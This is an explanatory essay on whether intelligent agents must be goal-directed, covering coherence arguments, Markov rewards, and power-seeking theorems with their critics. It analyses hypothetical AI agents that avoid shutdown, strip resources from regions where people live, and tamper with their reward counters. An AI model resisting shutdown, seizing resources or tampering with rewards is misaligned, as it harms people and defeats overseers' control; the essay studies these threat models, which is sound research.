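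In everyday life we ignore such differences. If you refuse my offer of an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later, I'll conclude that you are fickle. But having an ice cream is a different state from having an ice cream and remembering that you refused one, and caring about the difference violates none of the axioms. It wouldn't be sensible to ignore memories altogether, either. Someone who visits San Jose, discovers she hates it and goes home has made a circular trip, but what she learned may well have been worth the fare.

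One technical objection is that the laws of physics may be reversible at the smallest scale, in which case the exact present state of the universe fixes its whole past, including who read which book. Ngo replies that our expectations about AI shouldn't depend on such things. Besides, if the objection worked, preferences over states would be as unrestricted as preferences over trajectories.

Ngo concludes that coherence over states has content only if we describe states by the features humans consider important, but leave out the important features that extend over time. That content then comes from our choice of features rather than from the axioms. Ngo would rather give up on formal coherence as a way to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though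 he stood by the essay's general argument.

### Rewards added up over time

Reinforcement learning uses something in between. At each step the agent gets a numerical reward, called a Markov reward, that depends only on the current state and action. It tries to maximise the expected sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted. Markov rewards can take account of what happens along the way, which a utility function over final states can't. But a utility function over histories can express more, because a Markov reward can't depend on what came before unless the state records it. Suppose we give the writer of the timeless book one point for each year in which somebody reads it. If nobody reads it for one year in a thousand, she loses only one point, even though she wanted no gaps at all.

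Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed what he called the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out how much would follow if we also accepted John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Reinforcement learning would then be enough, in principle, to build AI. (McCarthy's definition also settles the question of whether intelligence involves goals, but only in the way that Omohundro did, by putting goals into the definition.)

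Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, investigated which tasks a Markov reward can express. In their setup, a designer's task may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of some fixed length. For each kind, they prove that there are cases in which no Markov reward will get a reward-maximising agent to do what the designer wants.

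The courier robot provides a simple example. Suppose the state records only the day, and we want the robot to take the same route on Monday and Tuesday. We don't mind whether it takes the bridge twice or the road twice, as long as it doesn't switch. Write $r_M(B)$ for the reward for taking the bridge on Monday, and so on. The totals are

$$V(BB) = r_M(B) + r_T(B), \qquad V(RR) = r_M(R) + r_T(R),$$
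$$V(BR) = r_M(B) + r_T(R), \qquad V(RB) = r_M(R) + r_T(B).$$

Both $V(BB)+V(RR)$ and $V(BR)+V(RB)$ contain each of the four rewards exactly once, so

$$V(BB) + V(RR) = V(BR) + V(RB).$$

If BB and RR are both optimal, then BR and RB must be too, since neither can exceed the maximum and their sum is twice the maximum. Even if BB and RR have different values, they can't both beat BR and RB, because then the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. The same equation holds for discounted rewards and for longer runs, provided the robot's choice of action in a state doesn't affect how often it visits each state. In those cases, we multiply each reward by the discounted number of visits to its state.

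Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must take each action in exactly one of two states. They report that the task is impossible to express whatever the discount rate and however the actions move the agent between states. Their proofs suggest this is because, under any Markov reward, we can get from a worse policy to an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever making the policy worse. But if we start with "bridge both days" and change one day at a time, we can't get to "road both days" without passing through a policy that switches routes. A more familiar example is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it is.

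Suppose the task is less demanding, and any policy except RR is acceptable. One point for each bridge gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the three acceptable policies all score higher than RR. But if those three must be equally good, the equation implies that RR is equally good too.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by generating random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks were inexpressible, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. However, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

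This difficulty does not arise if the task is to follow one particular policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, observe that a reward of $+1$ for the action the policy would take, and $-1$ for any other action, always works when the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This is Shah's construction again, with states in place of histories. For example, a machine that twitches in every state maximises a Markov reward that gives it $+1$ for twitching. Knowing that an agent maximises a Markov reward therefore tells us very little about its purposes, although it does tell us something about its memory.

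We can tighten the restriction by letting the reward depend only on the state, not the action. One commenter on Shah's essay proposed something similar, with utility proportional to the time spent in each state. If a machine raises and lowers its arm forever, spending half its time in each position, the average value of "up" and "down" can't exceed the better of the two. Its behaviour is therefore optimal only if the two positions are equally good. But if the state also includes whether the arm is moving, we can assign a higher value to movement, and the machine is again a strict maximiser.

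### When a sum of rewards is enough

Instead of collecting counterexamples, Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions on preferences under which Markov rewards suffice. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. The four VNM axioms give a utility function $u$ over histories. If the reward may depend on the whole past, no further condition is necessary. The reward for a new step $t$ after a history $h$ can just be the amount by which that step changes the utility:

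$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is the utility of the complete history (taking the empty history to have utility 0). The hypothesis is then trivially true. But to compute the reward at each step, an agent might have to remember everything that has happened to it.

For a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom. They state it in terms of lotteries, and in terms of utilities it amounts to this. Take any two possible futures, $A$ and $B$, and put the same step $t$ in front of each. Then

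$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. In other words, the extra step may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it or create one where there was none. If we let $B$ be the empty history, with utility 0, we get

$$u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A).$$

So the utility of a history is a reward for its first step, $u(t)$, plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this repeatedly expresses the utility of the whole history as a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

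The courier that must repeat its route violates the fifth axiom. After a bridge on Monday, a bridge on Tuesday is better than a road, so the axiom implies that a bridge on Tuesday is better by itself. After a road on Monday, a road on Tuesday is better, so the axiom implies the opposite, which is a contradiction. The musician violates it too. If the final note is worth no more than silence by itself, the axiom implies that it is worth no more than silence even when she has just played the rest of the song.

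We can repair the first case by having Tuesday's state record Monday's route, so that "bridge after a bridge" is a step with its own reward. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that solves the problem this way. Enriching the state moves the memory from the reward function into the description of the world without making the preference any simpler.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had previously reached a similar result with a weaker condition, under which adding the same first step to two futures never changes their ranking. They found that representing such preferences may require a multiplier at each step as well as rewards. An undiscounted sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity, which corresponds to $\gamma(t)=1$ everywhere.

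The four older axioms also exclude some goals. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise profit while averaging at most 0.5 complaints a day. Plan A makes \$500 a day with 0.5 complaints, and plan B makes \$1,000 with 0.8, so the company has to choose A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the company carries out its plan or takes the day off, with no money and no complaints. Both gambles meet the limit, with averages of 0.25 and 0.4 complaints, so the company prefers the gamble with B. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits on averages can violate continuity as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three classes of task that cause difficulties: tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement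 Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that encoding a goal as a reward assumes that all its parts are comparable and can be traded off against each other. For example, a judge who thinks that justice and mercy have no common measure can't express her aims as a reward.

The fifth axiom matters most for the argument from intelligence to goals, because the usual coherence arguments don't support it. The musician doesn't lose money or anything else she values by caring whether she played the whole song. The claim that intelligent agents will maximise a Markov reward over some simple description of the world therefore needs support beyond the fact that they avoid exploitable mistakes.

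### Which differences can justify a preference

Philosophers argued about how finely to divide outcomes long before AI researchers took an interest. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) reviews the debate, which owes much to John Broome's work in the early 1990s.

In Broome's example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, yet he seems to have a good explanation for them.

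We can make Maurice's preferences transitive by splitting "home" into two outcomes, staying at home like a coward and staying at home without cowardice. He ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and cowardly home. But we can do this for anyone. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return but prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each pairing. If we split "Fiat" according to the alternative on offer, as with the courier's itineraries, Herb's preferences become transitive too. If such splits are always legitimate, no set of preferences can violate transitivity.

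Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Cowardice is a justifier, but a difference only in which alternative was rejected isn't. A rational person must be indifferent between outcomes when no justifier distinguishes them.

This makes transitivity a real constraint, but it conflicts with a view usually associated with David Hume, that rationality requires our preferences to be consistent and otherwise leaves their content up to us. Broome argues that decision theory can't make that view precise, because the consistency requirements are empty until we add a judgement about which preferences are reasonable.

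James Dreier is more hopeful about Hume. In *Rational preference* (1996), he asks whether decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, and notes that if Humeans are right, it must play a very large part in their account. Fine individuation threatens this project because it would leave the theory placing no constraint on anyone's preferences. According to Filipović, Dreier's criterion for separating outcomes relies on "non-practical" preferences, which are preferences between things the agent could never have to choose between. For example, nobody could offer Maurice a choice between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down the mountains, but he may still care which of them happens. This approach is appealing because the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes count as different. The worry is that Herb can insist that he too really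 cares which share he turned down.

Filipović argues that all the proposed criteria are either too permissive or unjustified. He challenges Broome's by changing Maurice's reason. Suppose that if Maurice turned down the mountains, he would stay at home watching a documentary about them and feel silly. To decide whether this feeling is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse in a way that matters, which is what we wanted the criterion to determine. If silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's feelings about car makers don't. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements like transitivity apply only in some domains.

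Another strand of this debate, close to the contrast between states and histories, concerns whether an outcome can include how it came about. A mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. If the outcomes are "the girl gets it" and "the boy gets it", and she values them equally at $u$, the coin toss has expected utility $\tfrac12 u + \tfrac12 u = u$, so she can't strictly prefer it. The standard fix is to count "the boy gets it after a fair toss" as a separate outcome, which makes part of the history part of the outcome. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that a consequentialist can't accept this fix, because consequentialism looks forward and the toss is in the past. But he doesn't conclude that the mother is irrational. He thinks rationality can't require us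 to look only forward, because that would exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from our deliberations.

We could use Broome's criterion to judge some preferences unreasonable, but it's less useful for predicting what an unfamiliar machine will do. A machine with strong preferences about which alternative it turned down may be irrational by Broome's standard, but it does no worse by its own preferences, so a money pump gives it no reason to change.

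### Grouping histories by what anyone cares about

Wei Dai proposed a definition of outcomes that tries to avoid both extremes. Yudkowsky had argued that whatever process improves an agent will tend to remove waste. What counts as waste depends on what that process optimises for, so Dai defined outcomes by the properties of histories that optimisation processes in our world might target. Formally, two histories count as the same outcome if and only if no optimisation process in the part of the universe that matters to us is likely to distinguish between them. Dai says this is not unusual, because decision theorists often take outcomes to be the broad possibilities that people care about.

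Nobody cares which exact sequence a randomly twitching machine follows, so histories that differ only in that sequence belong to the same group, and a utility function over groups cannot favour one over another. Grouping histories this way blocks Shah's construction and keeps the goals that a restriction to states wrongly removed. People do care whether a musician played the whole song or a friend kept a promise, so histories that differ in these ways belong to different groups.

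The proposal doesn't make twitching incoherent. If the group that contains the twitching has the highest utility, the machine is still optimal, though a different sequence would be equally optimal. To criticise the machine, we need to add that twitching wastes something, such as electricity, and that histories in which the machine sits still and saves it belong to a group with higher utility.

A harder question is whether the agent counts as one of the optimisation processes. If it does, a machine that cares about its exact sequence of twitches creates the distinction that Dai wanted to remove, and we have to know the machine's preferences before we can work out the groups. If it doesn't, the proposal assumes that the machine cares only about things that some other optimiser cares about. That may well be true of machines that people build and train for their own purposes, but it is a substantial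 assumption about where a machine's preferences come from.

Ngo replied, roughly, that if we are going to rely on empirical facts about which goals to expect, it doesn't help much to go via coherence arguments. Dai answered that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" had at least one reasonable interpretation that Shah's criticism didn't apply to. He also said he wasn't sure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky had wanted to draw from the claim.

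In a later exchange, another commenter went further. He argued that, whatever a superintelligent AI cares about, the right set of outcomes must be larger than the set of states, because states leave out things that matter, but smaller than the set of all histories, because otherwise it would allow an AI that was visibly stupid. His best guess was that the VNM theorem would keep most of its worrying implications with a set of intermediate size. Ngo replied that nobody had made the argument for this. He gave the example of an agent whose goal is to follow a moral rule, and whose best strategy might be to behave in ways that look like a violation of the axioms. Dai's groups do allow for such an agent, since people care a great deal about whether others follow moral rules. An agent could therefore be coherent over Dai's outcomes while wanting only to keep its word.

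## How preferences over world-states lead to seeking resources and control

An agent that cares only about how the world ends up often has reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, for almost any state it might prefer, whereas an agent that wants only to keep its word has no general reason to do either. If only the result matters, any way of reaching it is acceptable, including breaking in or stealing. The more results an agent can bring about, the more likely it is that the one it prefers is among them.

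The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argued in 2012 that some means raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so agents with very different goals will probably pursue those means. The standard examples are staying in operation and acquiring resources, which Omohundro had already included among his "drives".

### Counting the states an agent can reach

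Suppose a technician comes to shut down the courier robot. It can let her and stay in the workshop, or it can drive away and finish at the north depot, the south depot or the harbour. Its preferences depend only on which of these four final states comes about, and shutdown leaves only one of them possible.

We don't know its utilities, so suppose they are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four lie beyond the second move, so

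$$P(\text{driving away is best}) = \tfrac34.$$

With $n$ final states beyond the second move, the probability is $n/(n+1)$. The robot needn't value its own survival for this to hold. If it most wants to be at the harbour, it drives away because it can't get there from the workshop.

Describing the states in more detail doesn't strengthen the case for shutdown. We could count a workshop with the radio on and one with the radio off as different states, but a robot with no working motors can't choose between them, so it still has only one outcome available.

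The probability does change if utilities are assigned to the robot's actions. Suppose that shutdown disconnects the motors but leaves the computer running, and that after its first move the robot issues one more command (north, south or harbour). In the workshop the command has no effect, but it is still part of the history, so there are now three possible histories after each first move. If each of the six has an independent utility from the same distribution, the best is equally likely to follow either move, and the probability that driving away is best falls to $\tfrac12$.

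### When extra resources are worth taking

In the courier example, we know nothing about the robot's utilities. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) instead considered an agent with a given utility function and asked when it would take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use resources up or produce more. The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state, and its total utility is the sum of these, so how a region got into that state doesn't matter. The agent knows the outcome of every strategy and picks one with the highest total utility.

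Call one region $h$, and suppose the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that every state of $h$ has the same utility. Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from $h$. Now suppose three things:

- the agent can extract resources from $h$ without running down its own stock
- those resources are enough to carry out some plan in the other regions
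- that plan yields more than $u$.

Then every optimal strategy takes resources from $h$, because a strategy that takes nothing from $h$ gets at most $u$ elsewhere. The plan gets more than $u$ there, and $h$ itself contributes the same amount either way.

The third condition is the important one, because it requires that extra resources raise the utility the agent can attain. A machine that gets a point for each twitch its policy prescribes already has the highest possible score, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that wants as much twitching as possible does meet the condition, because with more metal it could build more things that twitch. Shah agrees that a superintelligent agent of this second kind would be a threat.

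Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the result to agents that care a little about $h$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference the state of $h$ can make to the agent's utility. If the plan yields more than $u + \Delta$ in the other regions, every optimal strategy still takes resources from $h$.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently ruins the cell. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

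Suppose the agent's own region is 0000 and the region where people live is 0110. Each 1 is worth 1 point in the agent's region and $w$ points in the people's region.

If $w=0$ and the agent leaves the people alone, it can burn two of its own cells and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four of the people's cells instead, it can turn all of its own into 1s and score 4.

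If $w=0.4$, burning the people's whole region still scores 4. The best plan that spares their two 1s is to burn their two 0s and one cell at home, then turn the remaining three cells at home into 1s. That scores $3 + 2(0.4) = 3.8$, so the agent burns the whole region. This fits the theorem, since $u + \Delta = 2 + 1.6 = 3.6$, which is less than 4.

If $w=0.6$, the sparing plan scores 4.2 and the agent leaves the 1s alone. But it still burns the 0s, which harms the people if they liked their region as it was. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that whenever the agent gives a region positive weight, it leaves at most one 0 there. If it gives the region no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every cell in the region except perhaps one.

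The general theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region, which could be as mild as putting a solar panel in a field. In the toy Bit Universe, the agent strips the region because every unit of energy is useful until no 0s are left. How much an agent takes depends on how long additional resources keep helping it achieve its goal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave us alone because there are plenty of resources in space. An agent that can take both the asteroids and the Earth has no reason to stop at the asteroids, unless taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it gains. They give a similar answer to people who expect the AI to trade with us. It will trade as long as trade gets it more than force would, which is reassuring only if it isn't much more powerful than we are.

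They also acknowledge that the model is simple. The agent exists outside its environment and always finds the best plan. A real system has to approximate, and we can't tell from the theorems which plans it would find.

### Most reward functions favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) generalised the kind of counting in the courier example. Shah is a co-author, so he does not deny that many goals favour power. The paper concerns Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. There are finitely many states, each with a reward, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Optimal policies represent highly intelligent agents.

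They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state $s$ and a discount factor $\gamma$,

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest discounted total reward that the agent can expect from $s$ onwards if the reward function is $R$. We subtract $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change the reward it gets there. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and the expectation is over the reward functions that the agent might have.

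Suppose the courier's rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If it's stuck in the workshop, it gets the workshop's reward forever, which is $\tfrac12$ on average. If it's at the gate, it can go to whichever of the two depots and the harbour has the highest reward and stay there. The highest of three uniform draws is $\tfrac34$ on average, so the gate has more power. The earlier probability that driving away is best is also $\tfrac34$, because if the highest of the three rewards is $m$, the workshop's reward is below it with probability $m$, and the average of $m$ is $\tfrac34$.

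Power depends on the distribution of reward functions. If we're certain that only the workshop has a reward, the workshop has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most reward functions" without choosing a distribution. They take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, whatever the original function, the action is strictly better than the alternative under at least as many shuffled versions as it is strictly worse. For example, four different values can be assigned to the courier's four final states in 24 ways. Six put the largest value on the workshop, and driving away is better in the other eighteen.

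Their first theorem concerns an agent choosing between two actions. It assumes that the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after the other, with different states in the corresponding places, and that the agent can't reach either set of futures without making this choice. The action with more futures is then optimal for most reward functions, at any discount rate. If a reward function strictly favours the other action, swapping the rewards of corresponding states produces one that strictly favours the action with more futures. Different functions stay different after the swap, so those that favour the action with fewer futures can't be in the majority.

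Exact copies are rare, so a second theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the states such an agent keeps revisiting affect that average. If it has several places where it could stay forever, it tends not to finish in any particular one. A robot might pass through the centre of a room, but for most reward functions it won't stay there. Since the agent can never leave a shutdown state, it tends to avoid entering one. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen and staying alive keeps thousands of others available. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though most are unrelated to the game's scoring.

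The theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Irregular randomness can destroy the necessary symmetry, and so can reversible actions, as a critic of the paper emphasised. If the robot can come back from the workshop, going there rules out few options. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This is possible because power is an average and so depends on how large the rewards are, while "most" counts only how many reward functions favour an action. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

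### Where convergence disappears

Turner later found that the theorems don't depend on Markov decision processes. The same argument works for any agent that maximises expected utility over a finite set of lotteries. He could then compare different kinds of utility function in the same environment. His example was an agent that flips pixels in an image, but the counting is easier with the courier.

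Suppose that if the robot drives away, it spends each of the next ten days at one of its three destinations. If it submits to shutdown, it spends all ten days in the workshop, issuing commands that have no effect. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of commands. As before, the utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.

| What the utility depends on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after driving away | Chance that driving away is best |
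|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot is on the last day | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything it observes | 1 | 59,049 | 59,049/59,050 |
| Everything it observes and every command it issues | 59,049 | 59,049 | 1/2 |

Convergence is much stronger for utilities over histories of observations (the middle row) than for utilities over final states, because a robot with ten days of freedom can produce far more histories than final states. The convergence disappears when the histories also include the robot's own commands.

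Shutdown leaves the robot in the workshop whatever commands follow. If the utility ignores commands, all 59,049 sequences after shutdown therefore count as one outcome, while the sequences after driving away lead to many different outcomes. If the utility depends on commands, each sequence counts as a separate outcome after either first move. We can then pair each history that begins with shutdown with one that begins with driving away, and swap their utilities. The swap turns every utility function that favours one first move into one that favours the other, so neither move is favoured by a majority of utility functions.

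In a deterministic environment, then, convergence disappears when every sequence of actions counts as a different outcome and each first move has equally many sequences after it. Utilities over world-states also meet this condition if the state includes a log of the agent's actions (a case of state augmentation). According to Turner, they also meet it if the laws of the environment are reversible and the agent can observe the whole state, because each sequence of actions then leads to a different state.

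This way of counting can seem artificial. If shutdown also stopped the computer, no further commands would follow and shutdown would lead to only one history, so driving away would be favoured as strongly as in the middle row. A better example might be a robot locked in an empty room, which can still turn its wheels in as many ways as a robot outside. If it cares about its exact sequence of wheel movements, being locked in doesn't make its preferences harder to satisfy.

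The absence of convergence doesn't make such agents safe, because half of the utility functions in the bottom row still favour avoiding shutdown. But we can't predict whether an agent will favour avoiding shutdown just from knowing that it has a utility function of this kind, and Turner expects optimal behaviour for a typical one to look like random twitching. He concluded that the incentives come from caring about observations or world-states, and pointed out that some proposed designs, such as AI that takes whichever action its overseer would approve of, select actions on a different basis.

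Turner's result led to a small dispute about coherence arguments. One side held that coherence is sometimes enough for instrumental convergence, depending on what the agent is coherent over. The other replied that specifying what the agent is coherent over is an extra assumption, like assuming that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for itself. One participant concluded that they disagreed only about the word "assumption". That seems right, since nobody in the exchange thought that convergence followed from coherence regardless of what the agent is coherent over.

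### Which mistakes in a goal are dangerous

The danger from a slightly wrong utility function also depends on whether the function is defined over world-histories or world-states. If a function that should assign 1 only to acceptable histories also assigns 1 to the one in which Shah stubs his toe, the worst possible result of the error is that he stubs his toe.

Shah contrasts this with a mistake about a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. If the function counts happy experiences but ignores whether they are real, it gives the wrong score to an enormous number of histories at once, including those in which everybody lives in a pleasant simulation. Simulating happy experiences might take fewer resources than producing them any other way, so a maximiser may well choose one of those histories. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that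 a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

An error about even one history can be catastrophic, because if a utility function mistakenly gives its highest score to a history in which everybody dies, an agent that can bring that history about will do so. Shah's example is harmless because of what happens in the history and because that history scores no higher than the acceptable ones. Still, one harmless case is enough to show that a slightly wrong utility function isn't always catastrophic. People who expect catastrophe are thinking of functions with simple, high-level goals, and those functions lead to goal-directed behaviour anyway.

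Shah makes a related point about reward tampering, also known as wireheading, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. Suppose a counter in the office gives the courier robot one point per delivery, and the robot could break in and set the counter to a million. The robot would strongly prefer breaking in if it ranked plans by the reading it expects on the counter, but not if it ranked them by the number of parcels it expects to deliver, because breaking in takes time and delivers no parcels.

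So the worry applies to explicit reward maximisers, systems that calculate which action will bring the most reward, however they get it. A standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The worry also applies to an agent that judges a change to its utility function by the new function, because it will prefer one that is easy to satisfy. Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, argued that the problem goes away if the agent judges the change by its current function. Shah doubts that AI systems have to be reward maximisers, though he says he doesn't know how to build ones that reliably avoid reward tampering.

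### What the critics dispute

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) discusses Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model and Turner and colleagues' theorems, and raises five challenges to results like these without claiming that the proofs are wrong. One challenge concerns the distribution over goals, and the other four concern the step from the theorems to the conclusion that an AI might disempower humanity.

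The challenge about goals is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the AI's designers. Thorstad wants to know which goals designers will choose, and we can't find that out by shuffling rewards. If a reward function gives 1 to the workshop and 0 to the courier's other three final states, three of its four shuffled versions favour driving away. But a designer who wants the robot to accept shutdown will deliberately choose the fourth, which rewards the workshop. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that someone has to argue for this difficulty rather than assume it. Assuming i.i.d. utilities has the same weakness. If the robot's utility depends only on whether it is still running, the two depots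 and the harbour all have the same utility, and the probability in the first example falls from $\tfrac34$ to $\tfrac12$.

Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who assumes for the sake of argument that agents' desires are random. Gallow finds that instrumentally rational agents with such desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and give them more options later. The first bias appears even in a simple choice between A, B and a coin toss between them. The toss can never be strictly best, because its expected utility is halfway between those of A and B. But Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

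Gallow disputes the idea that rationality alone leads agents to acquire resources. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who assume that the agent can use extra resources to get more of what it wants. To conclude that rational agents will seek resources, we also need the empirical premise that money, energy and influence usually increase what an agent can do. That premise is plausible, but it isn't a theorem about rational choice. Turner likewise acknowledges that his results don't directly show that most goals favour gaining money or social influence.

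Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it will help us much to predict behaviour, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. Suppose the courier can have keys to both depots, or to the south depot and the harbour. Neither set of keys includes the other, so which gives it more power depends on where it might want to go. A master key would clearly give it more power than either set. This may help explain why Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. His criticism concerns how we apply the theorems rather than whether they are true, since in many real choices neither set of options contains a copy of the other.

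Thorstad's main objection to inferring catastrophe from the theorems is that a means can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. He has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even agents that do pursue power might not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want to be paid, few rob banks, and very few try to take over the world. He accuses the theorems' defenders of replacing the claim they need, that an agent would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, with the weaker claim that it has some incentive to keep its options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same objection, and adds that many later statements of the thesis go from claiming that something would help an agent achieve its goal to claiming that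 the agent will do it, as Bostrom's did.

The models can represent an agent with scruples, which makes the bank example less of a problem for them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, if a person won't rob a bank for any sum, then $\Delta$, the difference that the victims' region can make to total utility, is larger than the utility of anything the money could buy. The theorem then doesn't predict a robbery. However, this means that the prediction that an agent will seize resources depends heavily on its concern for everything else being small, and the theorem doesn't establish whether an AI's concern would be.

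Two more of Thorstad's challenges are about that concern. He thinks it odd to imagine an agent wise enough to overpower humanity but foolish enough for us to model it with simple reinforcement learning, which captures only part of human thought. He also objects that many of the theorems describe agents without much moral understanding or motivation, although AI systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. The first challenge is not very convincing as an objection to the models, since an optimal policy already gets its reward as well as any policy could, and a richer inner life wouldn't necessarily change what the agent pursued. Moral understanding wouldn't necessarily change that either, because an agent can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Thorstad separates understanding from motivation for this reason, and asks for an argument that advanced AI would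 lack the motivation. His remaining challenge is that some of the modelled threats have simple technical fixes, so they might never arise in practice.

Turner has become a sharp critic of his own theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post presenting the early results, in which he described the post as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the post treats the reward function as the trained system's goal. In his view, reward is a signal that changes the system during training, and the system needn't end up with reward as its goal.

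Turner's later paper with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), doesn't assume that the agent is optimal. It covers decision procedures that range from optimal to random, including some that learn from their environment. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the goal we give it, can change what it chooses. If for every setting that leads the courier to the workshop there are three that lead it elsewhere, then most settings lead it elsewhere, even if it plans badly. Turner and Tadepalli show that retargetability is sufficient for a tendency to seek power. This answers the objection that real systems aren't optimal, but "most settings" is still a count of possibilities, and a training process might not sample them evenly.

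## Intelligent agents that pursue no goal

An agent has a reason to gather resources or resist shutdown only if doing so would help it get something it wants. Whether an intelligent agent must want anything depends first on what we mean by "intelligent".

### Success at goals, or knowledge of the world

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that it is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains how they turned this into a number. An environment is any computable process that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with a limit on the total reward. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

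$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the policy can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment, so simple environments count for more. AIXI, the theoretical reward maximiser, gets the highest possible score.

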